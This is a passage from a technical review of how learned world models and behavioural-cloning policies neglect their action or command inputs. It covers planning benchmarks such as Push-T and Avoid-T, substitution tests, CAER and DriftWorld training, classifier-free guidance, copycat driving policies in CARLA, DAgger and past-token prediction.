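A planner then used each model to search for actions that would reach a goal 25 steps ahead. In each round, it tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted outcomes were closest to the goal, and generated new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, the agent carried out the resulting plan. It could plan at most twice per episode. This indirectly tests whether the model responds to actions, because the planner can choose between two sequences only if the model predicts different outcomes for them.

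| Model working from images | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Push-T anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 56.7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| DriftWorld | 43.3% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 14.0% |
| IRASim | 5.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

The drops on Avoid-T are large, although IRASim's is not very informative because the planner rarely succeeded with it even on the original task. Sensorimotor World Model's performance did not drop. The model has the same basic design as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer the action from two successive frames. Liu and colleagues similarly added a recogniser to Tacotron to infer the text from the sound.

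The extra task may have helped Sensorimotor World Model on Avoid-T, but the comparison with LeWorldModel does not isolate the task's effect. Sensorimotor World Model also received one past frame instead of three and lacked a separate training term that LeWorldModel has. It did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

Errors in the predicted frames were a poor predictor of planning success. DriftWorld's one-step error was 29% lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, yet no plan succeeded on Avoid-T. In another environment, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, the new task was to follow a triangular route. DriftWorld's error fell to about 1% of its original value, but its planning success fell from 90% to 73%. Error averaged over all pixels can be low even if the model misplaces a small moving agent.

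### Predictors that receive the true state

A model that works from images can fail because it misreads the image or because it mispredicts the action's effect. To separate these causes, Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors on the simulator's exact positions and angles. Two were transformers that took in the action in different ways, and the third was a small generative model based on DriftWorld.

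| Task | Transformer, action adjusts each layer | Transformer, action added to the input | Small generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 92.7% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Avoid-T | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Stack-T | 70.7% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| Push-T anti-goal | 81.3% | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 74.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Avoid-Peg | 92.0% | 89.3% | 80.7% |
| Extract-Peg | 16.7% | 25.3% | 19.3% |

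In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg, the arm must move around the target box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg, it must pull the peg out and put it elsewhere.

The near-perfect results on Avoid-T are evidence against the simplest explanation of the earlier failures, which is that the link between scene and action in the demonstrations is enough to cause a collapse. These predictors learned from demonstrations with the same link and still succeeded. The image-based models probably failed because they had trouble representing unfamiliar images, or because their representations gave the planner a poor measure of distance to the goal.

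Free movement is also easy to recombine. The agent's next position is roughly its current position plus a displacement that depends on the action, so a model that learns what "left" does near the block can apply this anywhere. Nam and colleagues prove more generally that a model's error on a new combination is limited by its errors on the familiar pieces, provided three conditions hold. Each part of the next state must depend on only a few inputs, the model must have learned each of these dependencies correctly, and training must have covered all the relevant values of those inputs. A collapsed model has not learned all the dependencies correctly, so the result does not apply to it.

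Contact breaks this simple pattern because the result of a push depends on the positions of the agent and the block together. On Stack-T, the predictors' one-step errors were 70 to 476 times as large as on Push-T. The largest ratio looks worse than it is because that model's error on Push-T was tiny, about 0.000005 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.0024 on Stack-T. But planning success also fell in every contact task in the table.

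These failures may have causes other than condition neglect. A model may respond to a push but predict the wrong rotation because it has rarely seen a push from that side. The new tasks may also be harder. Nam and colleagues use them only for testing and train no model on Extract-Peg, for example, so their results don't show how much success was possible with the right data.

### Changing the action in a fixed scene

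The more direct evidence for neglect comes from an experiment on LeWorldModel. Nam and colleagues kept a training scene $s$ fixed, replaced its recorded action $a$ with each action in a set $A$, and measured how much the network's internal representation $\phi$ changed:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a' \in A} \left\| \phi(s, a) - \phi(s, a') \right\|$$

The substitution test for Push-T used a set of nine actions, one for staying still and eight for moving in different directions. Choosing actions for Insert-Peg was harder because each action consists of five motor commands with no obvious direction. Nam and colleagues therefore chose recorded actions that moved the hand to points on a roughly even grid.

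The representation changed less in situations where the goal strongly constrained what the demonstrators did, such as when they headed for the gap between the two rooms or approached the block in Push-T. This happened in all four original environments. It fits a partial collapse, in which the network gives too much weight to the demonstrators' habits and too little to the supplied action.

Nam and colleagues note that a prediction with low sensitivity to actions can still be correct. An agent pressed against a wall, for example, moves less in response to some actions. A stronger test would run the same actions in the simulator and compare the real differences with the predicted ones, as the definition of condition neglect requires. In open space, an action should have the same effect everywhere, so a weak response there would be hard to justify.

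The experiment covered only LeWorldModel. A useful follow-up would test whether Sensorimotor World Model, which did so well on Avoid-T, responds more evenly.

### A measure for models that infer their actions

Some world models learn from videos with no recorded actions. Wu and colleagues give the example of Genie, which learns interactive environments this way. In such a model, an "action" can be a code inferred from the change between two frames, so a tester has no recorded command to replace.

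A substitution test is still possible. From the same past frames, the model generates one continuation using actions inferred from the real video and another using random actions. The tester then measures how closely each matches the real continuation. A common measure for images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which rises as the mean squared error $E$ falls. The difference between the two scores is

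$$\Delta\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{inferred}}}$$

If the error is 0.001 with the inferred actions and 0.004 with random ones, the difference is 6 decibels. If the model ignores its actions, the two errors are equal on average and the difference is zero.

As in other substitution tests, a positive difference does not show that the model responded correctly. A random action should produce a particular movement, but this measure only checks that the result differs from the original video. The inferred action also comes from the real next frame, so it could include other information, such as a change in lighting, that would raise the score without making the model more controllable.

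Scores from different videos are also hard to compare. Moving a camera changes most of the picture, while moving a small gripper changes very little. A model could therefore respond perfectly to gripper commands and still score lower than a model that responds poorly to camera commands.

### Predictions checked against real robots

Comparing a predicted video with what a real robot did under the same commands avoids some of these problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Most of the Way There* with Dianjing, a world model made from a general-purpose video generator with 33 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and trained a small addition on about 65 hours of robot video.

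The score combines judgements of whether objects end up in the right state, whether the important area of the picture looks right, and whether the interaction happens in the right place. On the validation set, the original generator scored 24.5. Training on robot videos without the actions raised this to 38.7, and adding the actions raised it to 52.7. The second gain is good evidence that the model uses the actions, because the version without them serves as a baseline.

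The gain was larger when a learned policy controlled the robot than when a human did. Adding the actions raised the score from 38.0 to 64.4 with the policy, and from 45.1 to 61.6 with a human operating the same type of robot in episodes of ordinary length. One possible reason is that the policy's actions were harder to guess from the scene, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

A video model must predict how the robot's movements affect objects, as well as the movements themselves. In one example, the robot hung up a yellow towel and then a pink one. In the video from a rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, the arms moved as commanded but the yellow towel stayed on the table. Measuring only the arms' movements would have missed this error.

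### The future frame that training reveals

The largest further improvement to Dianjing came from a change that added no new information about the actions. The generator starts from random noise and removes it gradually. In training, it receives a real future frame $x$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$ and has to recover the frame. A common form of the mixture is

$$z = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,\epsilon$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 for a clean frame to 1 for pure noise. The model therefore has a third source of information besides its history and its condition, because the noisy frame partly reveals the result of the action.

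Suppose a movement to the left makes a pixel −1, a movement to the right makes it +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At $\tau = 0.5$, guessing the direction from the sign of $z$ is right 84% of the time. With 100 such pixels, each with independent noise, a guess from the sign of their average is almost always right, so the action adds almost no information. At $\tau = 0.9$, a guess from one pixel is right only 54% of the time, and a guess from the average of 100 pixels about 87%, so the action is still useful.

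Wang and colleagues moved most of the training to high noise levels, with more than half of the training signal at 0.9 or above. The average score rose from 52.7 to 61.2. They explain the gain by saying that a generator settles motion and layout at high noise and fills in appearance later. Both this explanation and the argument about information imply that training at low noise gives the model little reason to learn what the action does.

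The improved score measures agreement with real robot runs, so it reflects the model's response to actions more directly than an image-quality test would. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the action while keeping the scene fixed, so some of the gain could come from predicting motion better in general.

### Classifier-free guidance

*Classifier-free guidance* is a standard way to strengthen a condition when a diffusion model generates its output. During training, the model sometimes receives no action, so it learns to predict both with and without one. At each step of generation, it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

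$$\hat{v} = v(z, \varnothing) + w\left[v(z, a) - v(z, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $v(z, a)$ is the prediction with the action and $v(z, \varnothing)$ is the prediction without it, both using the same past frames. The guidance strength is $w$, and setting $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prediction.

To illustrate the formula, suppose $v$ is the predicted horizontal movement of a robot's hand in pixels, with positive numbers meaning right. The command is to move 4 pixels left, but the demonstrators usually moved 4 pixels right from this position.

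| The model's response to "left" | Without the action | With the action | After guidance with $w = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| Correct | 4 | −4 | −60 |

Guidance corrects the weak response in this example, but it cannot help a model that has learned no response, and it badly distorts a response that was already right. A single value of $w$ therefore works poorly for a model that neglects its action only in some situations, as LeWorldModel appears to. The distortion may be less extreme in real generation, which applies the formula over many steps to whole pictures.

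When Wang and colleagues added guidance on the action to an early version of Dianjing, the average score fell from 51.6 to 48.0. They do not isolate the cause, but the model already responded to its actions before they added guidance, so guidance may have made it overshoot. The result comes from one model, but it suggests that strengthening a model's response to the condition can make that response less accurate.

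### Weighting the loss by the effect of the action

*CAER* uses the same two predictions during training instead of generation. Fang and colleagues remove the action from 10% of the training examples, the reverse of history dropout, so that the model learns to predict without it. This makes it possible to compare the two predictions, but does not by itself train the model to use the action more.

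For each of the other examples, the model predicts with and without the action from the same noisy video. The size of the difference at each position $i$ in the video is

$$S_i = \left\| v(z, a)_i - v(z, \varnothing)_i \right\|$$

Dividing $S_i$ by its average over all positions gives a weight $\rho_i = S_i / \bar{S}$, which multiplies the ordinary squared error at that position. Suppose a video has ten positions, and $S$ is 1.1 at the robot's hand and 0.1 at each of the other nine. The average is 0.2, so the hand gets a weight of 5.5 and every other position gets 0.5. The method shifts weight to the hand while keeping the total at ten.

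Fang and colleagues tested this on four tasks, starting from the same 5-billion-parameter video generator each time. The ordinary method weighted every position equally.

| Task | Ordinary training | CAER |
|---|---|---|
| Following a camera path | 0.641 | 0.661 |
| Robot manipulation, LIBERO | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| Two-armed robot manipulation, RoboTwin | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| Animating a given pose | 0.742 | 0.775 |

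These overall scores mix control with picture quality. The separate measures of control were less favourable. On camera control, one score for following the path fell from 0.62 to 0.55. Trajectory accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.85 on LIBERO but fell from 0.28 to 0.26 on RoboTwin. Much of the overall gain on LIBERO came from consistency between frames, which a model could improve without following its actions any better.

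The results also depend heavily on the settings. Fang and colleagues tried six combinations of action dropout and noise level on RoboTwin and camera control. Only the default, with 10% dropout and a noise level of 0.5, beat ordinary training on both. With 20% dropout, for example, the camera score was 0.547, below the 0.641 of ordinary training. They report one score per setting and no variation between runs, so the small improvement on RoboTwin in particular could be due to chance.

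Fang and colleagues qualify the word "causal" in the method's full name, *Causal Action Effect Reweighting*. The noisy video is made from footage of what really happened, which was itself a result of the action, so removing the action from the model's input does not remove its influence. The difference $S$ measures how much the action adds to the prediction once the noisy future is available, not the effect of performing a different action. They argue that this is enough because the method needs only a rough ranking of positions.

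Another difficulty arises when the model neglects its action completely. $S$ should then be zero everywhere, and any remaining differences are mostly accidental, but dividing by a small average can turn them into large weights. The 10% of examples without an action ensure that every position receives some training. However, they train the prediction made without the action, so they can teach the missing response only indirectly. CAER may therefore be better at improving an existing response to actions than at creating one.

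### Discouraging a copy of the current frame

DriftWorld targets copying directly. Its training pulls generated frames towards the real next frame and pushes them away from other frames that the model has generated. Lu and colleagues add the current frame to the set that the model should move away from. Leaving aside a factor for the size of each step, the direction of the correction is

$$y^{+} - \bar{y}^{-}$$

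where $y^{+}$ is the real next frame and $\bar{y}^{-}$ is a weighted average of the frames to avoid. Suppose a robot's hand is at position 10 now and at position 14 in the next frame, while the model's own guesses average 12. The correction is 2 units to the right. If the current frame gets as much weight as all the guesses together, the average becomes 11 and the correction grows to 3.

This discourages the model from predicting no change, but it does not specifically reward the model for using the action. A model that ignored the action and always predicted the demonstrator's usual movement would also produce frames that differ from the current one. In the collapse that Nam and colleagues describe, the model predicts plenty of movement but does not base it on the action.

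Lu and colleagues tested the added term on recordings of a real robot. Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far a set of generated videos is from real ones, fell from 191 to 63, and PSNR improved. Giving more weight to moving regions also had a large effect on the video distance. Both metrics measure image or video quality under the recorded actions, so neither tests what the model would predict for a different action.

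In a planning experiment on Push-T, an existing controller proposed 50 action sequences for each decision, DriftWorld predicted their outcomes, and a separate network chose the best. This raised the final overlap between the block and its target from 0.635 to 0.772, while the same network trained with ordinary squared error reached only 0.639. DriftWorld must have responded to differences between the proposals, or choosing among its predictions would not have helped so much. But the experiment compares whole training methods and does not isolate the effect of the added term.

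The proposals also came from a controller trained to push the block, so most of them were probably close to what the demonstrators did. In AnyGoal, which required less familiar behavior, DriftWorld never succeeded on Avoid-T. Part of that failure may be due to the planner, which judged DriftWorld's outcomes by comparing pixels and could easily have given too little weight to the position of a small agent.

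### Noise on past frames

Another approach is to add noise to the past frames during training. Like history dropout, this makes the history less informative. The noise hides small differences between frames first, so the hand's speed is harder to infer from them and the command becomes more useful for predicting the next frame.

The method is less suited to the problem in AnyGoal. Even a fairly noisy picture shows where the block is, which is all a model needs to guess that the demonstrator will move towards it. Noise strong enough to remove that clue would hide the block, which the model also needs to see to predict the result of a push. Recordings with more varied actions would address the cause more directly.

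Longer or sharper video after such training, or after training on the model's own predictions, may reflect only reduced exposure bias. When Lu and colleagues trained DriftWorld on its own predictions in a second stage, the Fréchet video distance fell from 68 to 63 and PSNR rose slightly, but they did not test different actions.

Keeping a clean old frame available to the model can make copying worse. Wang and colleagues held the first frame fixed as a reference to stabilise long videos, but the model copied it, and the score on long videos of one robot fell by 10.5 points.

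### Refreshing the history when the instruction changes

In long videos, an old instruction can persist because of the *cache*, where many generators save the results of their internal calculations on past frames to avoid repeating them. If those calculations combined the frames with the instruction in force at the time, the cache still contains traces of "walk" after the user has typed "sit down".

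A system can refresh the cache by processing the same past frames again under the new instruction. This removes the old text but leaves the old movement visible in the frames, so a model that has learned to continue whatever it sees may keep the character walking. Refreshing the cache fixes the outdated input but not the model's learned neglect of the instruction.

Dianjing largely avoids the problem by generating long videos in separate chunks. Each new chunk receives the next set of actions, the initial image as a reference, and roughly the last ten frames of the previous chunk, in compressed form and without the internal calculations that produced them. This method raised the average score on long videos by 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues tested it for continuity over time, but not for how quickly the video responds to a sudden change of command. Measuring that would require switching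 the instruction at a known frame and counting the frames until the movement changes, with and without a refreshed history.

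## Control policies that copy their own past actions

A control policy chooses a machine's next action, such as how hard a car should brake. In *behavioural cloning*, engineers record an expert at work and train a network to predict each of the expert's actions $a_t$ from the observation $o_t$ at that moment. The training objective scores the network's predictions on the recording, regardless of how well the network itself drives.

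A single camera frame lacks some information needed for driving, such as the speed of the car ahead, so engineers often give the network the last few frames as well. But these frames also show how the driver's own car has been moving. If they are nearly identical, the car is standing still and the driver has probably been braking. The network can infer the last action $a_{t-1}$ from such clues and predict that the next one will be the same. Here the history is the past actions, which the network either receives directly or infers from old frames, and the condition is the current sensor input.

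*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that meets a pedestrian crossing the road. An expert brakes as soon as the pedestrian comes into view. Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows 20 seconds of driving followed by 5 seconds of braking. A network that always repeats the last action is wrong in one of about 250 frames, the one in which the driver first brakes. On the road, the network reaches that moment with a history of driving, so it drives on. The next frames in the recording show a slowing car, from which the network can predict more braking. The real car has not slowed, so the network lacks that cue and brakes late or not at all.

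Chuang and colleagues used repetitive driving data, recorded over 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in a simulator. Steering and acceleration, each on a scale from −1 to 1, hardly changed in 68.8% of steps (a squared change below 0.001) and changed substantially in 9.0% (a squared change of 0.1 or more).

### Extra information that makes driving worse

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, even though braking causes the light. With the dashboard covered, it has to use what it sees on the road, such as a pedestrian. *Causal confusion* is reliance on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*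 (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its symptoms as low error on recorded data and poor performance in use.

To produce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of five simulated tasks. The two control tasks were MountainCar, in which a car has to rock itself up a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The comparison policies used the same network and demonstrations but had no information about the previous action.

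All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The comparison policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, adding the number on the screen lowered the held-out error but also lowered the score.

A copy of the last action is an unusually easy shortcut because the network does not have to decode anything. De Haan and colleagues cite a more natural case, a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, which seems overstated. The reported spread in collisions was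 5.7 with history and 2.6 without, and the network may have suffered from exposure bias without copying its last action.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes training one network on randomly masked inputs and telling it which inputs are missing. The policy is then run with different masks, and the mask that earns the most reward is kept. There are $2^n$ masks for $n$ inputs, so the method fits a simple score for each input instead of trying every mask. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the on-screen number showing the previous action. It needed only tens of trial runs on MountainCar and Hopper, but testing masks on a real car in traffic would be unsafe.

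### A test for copied actions

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied policies that had to infer the previous action from their observations. They expected copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal past actions. Their six tasks used simulated robots, including Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. Each policy received only the robot's joint positions at the last two moments. It needed both sets of positions to work out how fast the joints were moving, but it could also infer the last action from them.

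Their test asks whether the clone's actions are easier to predict from its own past actions than the expert's are from the expert's. They recorded each policy in use and trained a small network to predict $a_t$ from the nine actions before it, without any observations. If $\epsilon_{\text{expert}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{clone}}$ are the mean squared errors of these predictions, the *action predictability ratio* is

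$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{clone}}}$$

and a value above 1 suggests copying. On Hopper, the errors were 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, a ratio of about 8. The clone was more predictable on all six tasks, and clones with higher ratios tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

The fault was also visible in the recordings. A Walker2D robot kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. With some cloned policies, HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

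The ratio is only indirect evidence about how much the clones use the condition, because the experiments do not vary the observation while holding the history fixed. A robot that has fallen over or makes only small movements may also be easy to predict, whatever caused the failure. Clones with two observations still earned more reward than clones with one on five of the six tasks, so copying reduced the benefit of the extra observation but did not eliminate it.

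### Hiding the last action from the policy

The remedy by Wen and colleagues splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which maps observations to features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which maps those features to an action. They train a third network, the adversary $D$, to predict the previous action from the features, while training the encoder to make this prediction difficult.

Hiding everything about the previous action would do too much damage. When $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ are almost always the same, features that reveal nothing about $a_{t-1}$ can reveal little about $a_t$ either. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. It can then guess the previous action in ordinary frames without the features, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common. The full objective is

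$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\right] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(D(\mu_t, a_t), a_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term trains the policy to imitate the expert. The last rewards the encoder for the adversary's errors, and $\mu_t$ is the average of the features before the encoder adds noise. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder for every bit it passes on, much as a variational autoencoder penalises its latent code.

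The table gives the prediction error from the copying test as a percentage of the expert's error, so a lower figure means more predictable actions. Rewards come from complete runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Error, plain clone | Error, with remedy | Reward, plain clone | Reward, with remedy | Reward, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12% | 26% | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 3% | 19% | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
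| Reacher | 22% | 205% | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 19% | 124% | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 55% | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

On the sixth task, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant, the remedy raised the reward from 1,750 to 2,150, compared with 2,348 for the expert. It helped on every task, though performance on Humanoid remained far from the expert's. On Reacher and Walker2D, the corrected policy's actions were less predictable than the expert's, so it may have lost some useful continuity between actions.

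A check on Hopper confirms that the adversary removed information about the previous action from the features. A new network given the plain clone's features and the next action recovered the previous action with an error of 0.0004. With the features trained against the adversary, the error was 0.0060, no better than the 0.0050 from the next action alone.

The same experiment shows that choosing between policies by their error on held-out recorded data can select the worse one. Adding the adversary without the bottleneck raised the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the policy's reward from 293 to 683.

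The cause of the improvement is less certain. Without the adversary, the bottleneck raised the reward on HalfCheetah to 1,260, as much as the full method did. On Ant, it raised the reward to 2,030, about 70% of the full method's gain. The bottleneck penalises all information, so targeting the previous action in particular was apparently unnecessary on HalfCheetah.

### Predicting the change in action

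Wen and colleagues had little success with camera images. Chuang and colleagues replaced the adversary with a two-stream network. The memory stream receives the current and past frames and learns to predict only the *action residual*, the change in action $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy stream receives the current frame and the memory stream's features $m_t$, and predicts the whole action. Training errors from the policy stream do not flow back into the memory stream, so they cannot train it to pass on the last action.

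The goal is to make the memory features informative about the next action beyond what the last action already reveals. This is again a conditional mutual information, and the residual gives a lower limit on it. Once $a_{t-1}$ is known, $a_t$ and $r_t$ determine each other, so

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = \mathrm{H}(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - \mathrm{H}(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \ge \mathrm{H}(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - \mathrm{H}(r_t \mid m_t)$$

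The inequality holds because dropping $a_{t-1}$ from the last term cannot reduce the uncertainty. $\mathrm{H}(r_t \mid a_{t-1})$ depends only on the data, so the memory stream raises the limit by predicting the residual better. When the driver is holding speed, the residual is zero and copying does not help.

The driving test used 25 routes in four kinds of weather in the CARLA simulator. A drive succeeded if the car finished in time without a collision. The table gives the number of successes in the training town, averaged over three training runs.

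| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Current frame and six past frames | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Adversary against the previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on frames where the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| Residual action prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Past frames again helped much more than they hurt, because one frame doesn't show how other cars are moving. The adversarial training that had worked on joint positions did worse on driving than plain behavioral cloning with past frames.

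Chuang and colleagues also ran the substitution test in reverse, keeping the current frame and replacing the history. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then filled the history with copies of the current frame, as if the car had been standing still. The plain policy stopped in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for residual action prediction. They count these stops as errors because nothing in the scene called for one. This result is the most direct evidence in these studies that a policy relied on its inferred past movement rather than on the current view of the road.

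Their explanation for the improvement is open to doubt. In one variant, the memory stream had to predict the *previous* action, which is the information it was supposed to leave out. The car still completed 47.0 dense-traffic runs, compared with 34.1 for the plain policy, and only 5 fewer than the full method. Most of the gain may therefore come from the separate streams rather than from the residual.

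### Cars that do not start again

Many of the plain policy's failures in CARLA were timeouts in which the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again. Driving researchers call this the *inertia problem*, and Chuang and colleagues trace it to the same cause as copying. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), who created the CARLA test, examined it in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

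As in the pedestrian example, the mistake adds little to the training loss, because a policy that never moves off from a red light is wrong only in the frame where the driver starts moving. A policy can make this mistake even without past frames, because a speed reading of zero already indicates that the car has been standing still. Chuang and colleagues withheld the speed from every policy in their CARLA experiment.

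An early remedy was a form of history dropout. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) saw similar symptoms in *ChauffeurNet*, a driving network, and randomly removed inputs that could reveal the car's past actions. Later tests of this idea gave mixed results. De Haan and colleagues found that dropout helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than their own method, and on only one of their Atari games, UpNDown. Wen and colleagues found that dropping past observations gave a lower reward than plain cloning on five of six robot tasks.

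The likely reason is that ChauffeurNet, as Wen and colleagues point out, kept the car's past motion in a separate input, which the researchers could remove without losing anything else. In Wen and colleagues' tasks, past joint positions revealed both the last action and the robot's speed, so removing them weakened the shortcut but also took away information the robot needed to balance. In CARLA, deleting past frames half the time raised successes only from 34.1 to 35.6 in dense traffic. Animation models needed heavier deletion in some cases, so 50% may also have been too little.

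### When a policy treats its own actions as evidence

When the expert knows something that the policy cannot observe, even a perfect learner can go wrong by copying its own past actions.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van in 1% of frames. The driver can see the pedestrian and the camera cannot. The driver always brakes if the pedestrian is there, and brakes for unrelated reasons in 1% of the other frames. Write $u$ for the presence of the pedestrian. In the recordings, braking is good evidence for $u$:

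$$P(u \mid \text{brake}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 50\%$$

If unrelated braking is independent from frame to frame, two braking frames in a row raise the probability to 99%. A policy that has learned these probabilities from the recordings is right to keep braking when its history shows the expert braking.

In use, however, the policy produced the braking itself. If it brakes once by chance, nothing has changed behind the van, and the probability of a pedestrian is still 1%. Causal inference marks this difference with the operator $\mathrm{do}$, which means that someone set a value from outside:

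$$P(u \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{brake})) = P(u) = 1\%$$

A policy that uses 50% instead is likely to brake again. It then treats the second braking action as further evidence and assigns a probability of almost 100% to a pedestrian who isn't there. More recordings would not help, because the policy's probabilities are already correct for recordings.

De Haan and colleagues use the same operator to define a policy that works when deployed: it must predict what the expert would do if someone *set* the inputs to certain values. In their dashboard example, switching the brake light on by hand would quickly show that the expert ignores it.

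This error depends on information that the expert had and the policy lacks. If the policy can see everything the expert responded to, past actions add no evidence about the world, and a perfect learner would have no reason to use them. Any copying must then have another cause, such as gradient starvation or simplicity bias. The two kinds of cause are hard to separate in the experiments so far, because most of those experiments deliberately gave the policy less information than the expert had.

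### What an expert's corrections change

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced *DAgger*, which collects new training data from the situations a policy reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. Engineers let a trained policy act and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The new data pair the policy's own histories with the expert's actions. If the car has failed to brake for the pedestrian, its history shows it driving, but the correct action is to brake. Copying the last action now causes a training error in every such frame, instead of only when the expert first braked.

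In recordings of the go/stop character, the last action predicts the next with 98% accuracy, and the command adds 0.141 bits per frame. If a copying policy runs until its actions are unrelated to the command, its last action is the correct next action half the time. When the training set contains equal numbers of recorded frames and frames from the copying policy, and the model cannot tell them apart, the last action is correct 74% of the time. The command then adds 0.83 bits per frame, almost six times as much as in the recordings alone.

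The same corrections also teach the policy that its own braking is not evidence of a pedestrian, because an expert who can see behind the van will answer "drive" after the policy has braked for no reason. Scheduled sampling, by contrast, keeps the recorded target even when the history the model generated has made that target wrong.

DAgger does not separate condition neglect from exposure bias, because it also trains the policy in the unfamiliar situations that its errors create. It can also require many expert queries. On Walker2D, Wen and colleagues measured a reward of 701 after 100 queries and 2,170 after 1,000, compared with 1,296 for their adversarial method, which used none. In CARLA's dense traffic, 150,000 queries raised the number of successes from 34.1 to 42.7, still fewer than with residual action prediction. A human driver acting as the expert would also have to judge situations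 that are dangerous to create.

Pfrommer and colleagues vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. Their method doesn't need a reward or an expert to question. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never masks an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two small control problems.

### Diffusion policies that use past actions too little

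Many recent robots use a *diffusion policy*, which gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, or *chunk*. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the copying test to such policies and found the opposite problem. An older type of policy, which uses regression to produce a single best guess, had a predictability ratio above 1, as in the earlier work. For diffusion policies, the ratio was far below 1, often by a factor of 10 to 100, meaning that their actions were much less connected to one another than the expert's were.

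The proposed remedy, *past-token prediction*, does the opposite of the adversary. The policy has to output its past actions as well as its future ones, which rewards it for keeping information about the past ones. The table gives success rates in simulation for short histories (two frames) and long ones (16 frames).

| Task | Regression, short | Regression, long | Diffusion, short | Diffusion, long | Diffusion, long, with past-token prediction |
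|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 64% | 31% | 67% | 59% | 62% |
| Square | 19% | 78% | 79% | 17% | 89% |
| Tool Hang | 14% | 40% | 51% | 0% | 75% |
| Transport | 48% | 51% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 43% | 100% | 28% | 20% | 98% |
| Long-horizon Square | 0% | 89% | 12% | 3% | 93% |

The two long-horizon tasks require the robot to remember something it can no longer see, such as where a block started. A long history made the plain diffusion policy perform worse on every task, and past-token prediction recovered nearly all of the lost performance. On four real-robot tasks, the method succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for a policy with a short history.

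The test identifies the regression policies as copycats, yet the longer history improved them on five of six tasks, sometimes enormously. A ratio above 1 therefore does not reliably indicate whether a policy's history is hurting it.

A low ratio is also ambiguous. It could mean that the policy ignores its recent actions, but a policy that handles objects badly and makes erratic corrections would also have unpredictable actions. Adding the last 16 actions to the input did not help without past-token prediction. This is consistent with the policy failing to use them, but also with it having a different problem.

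### Which differences explain the two results

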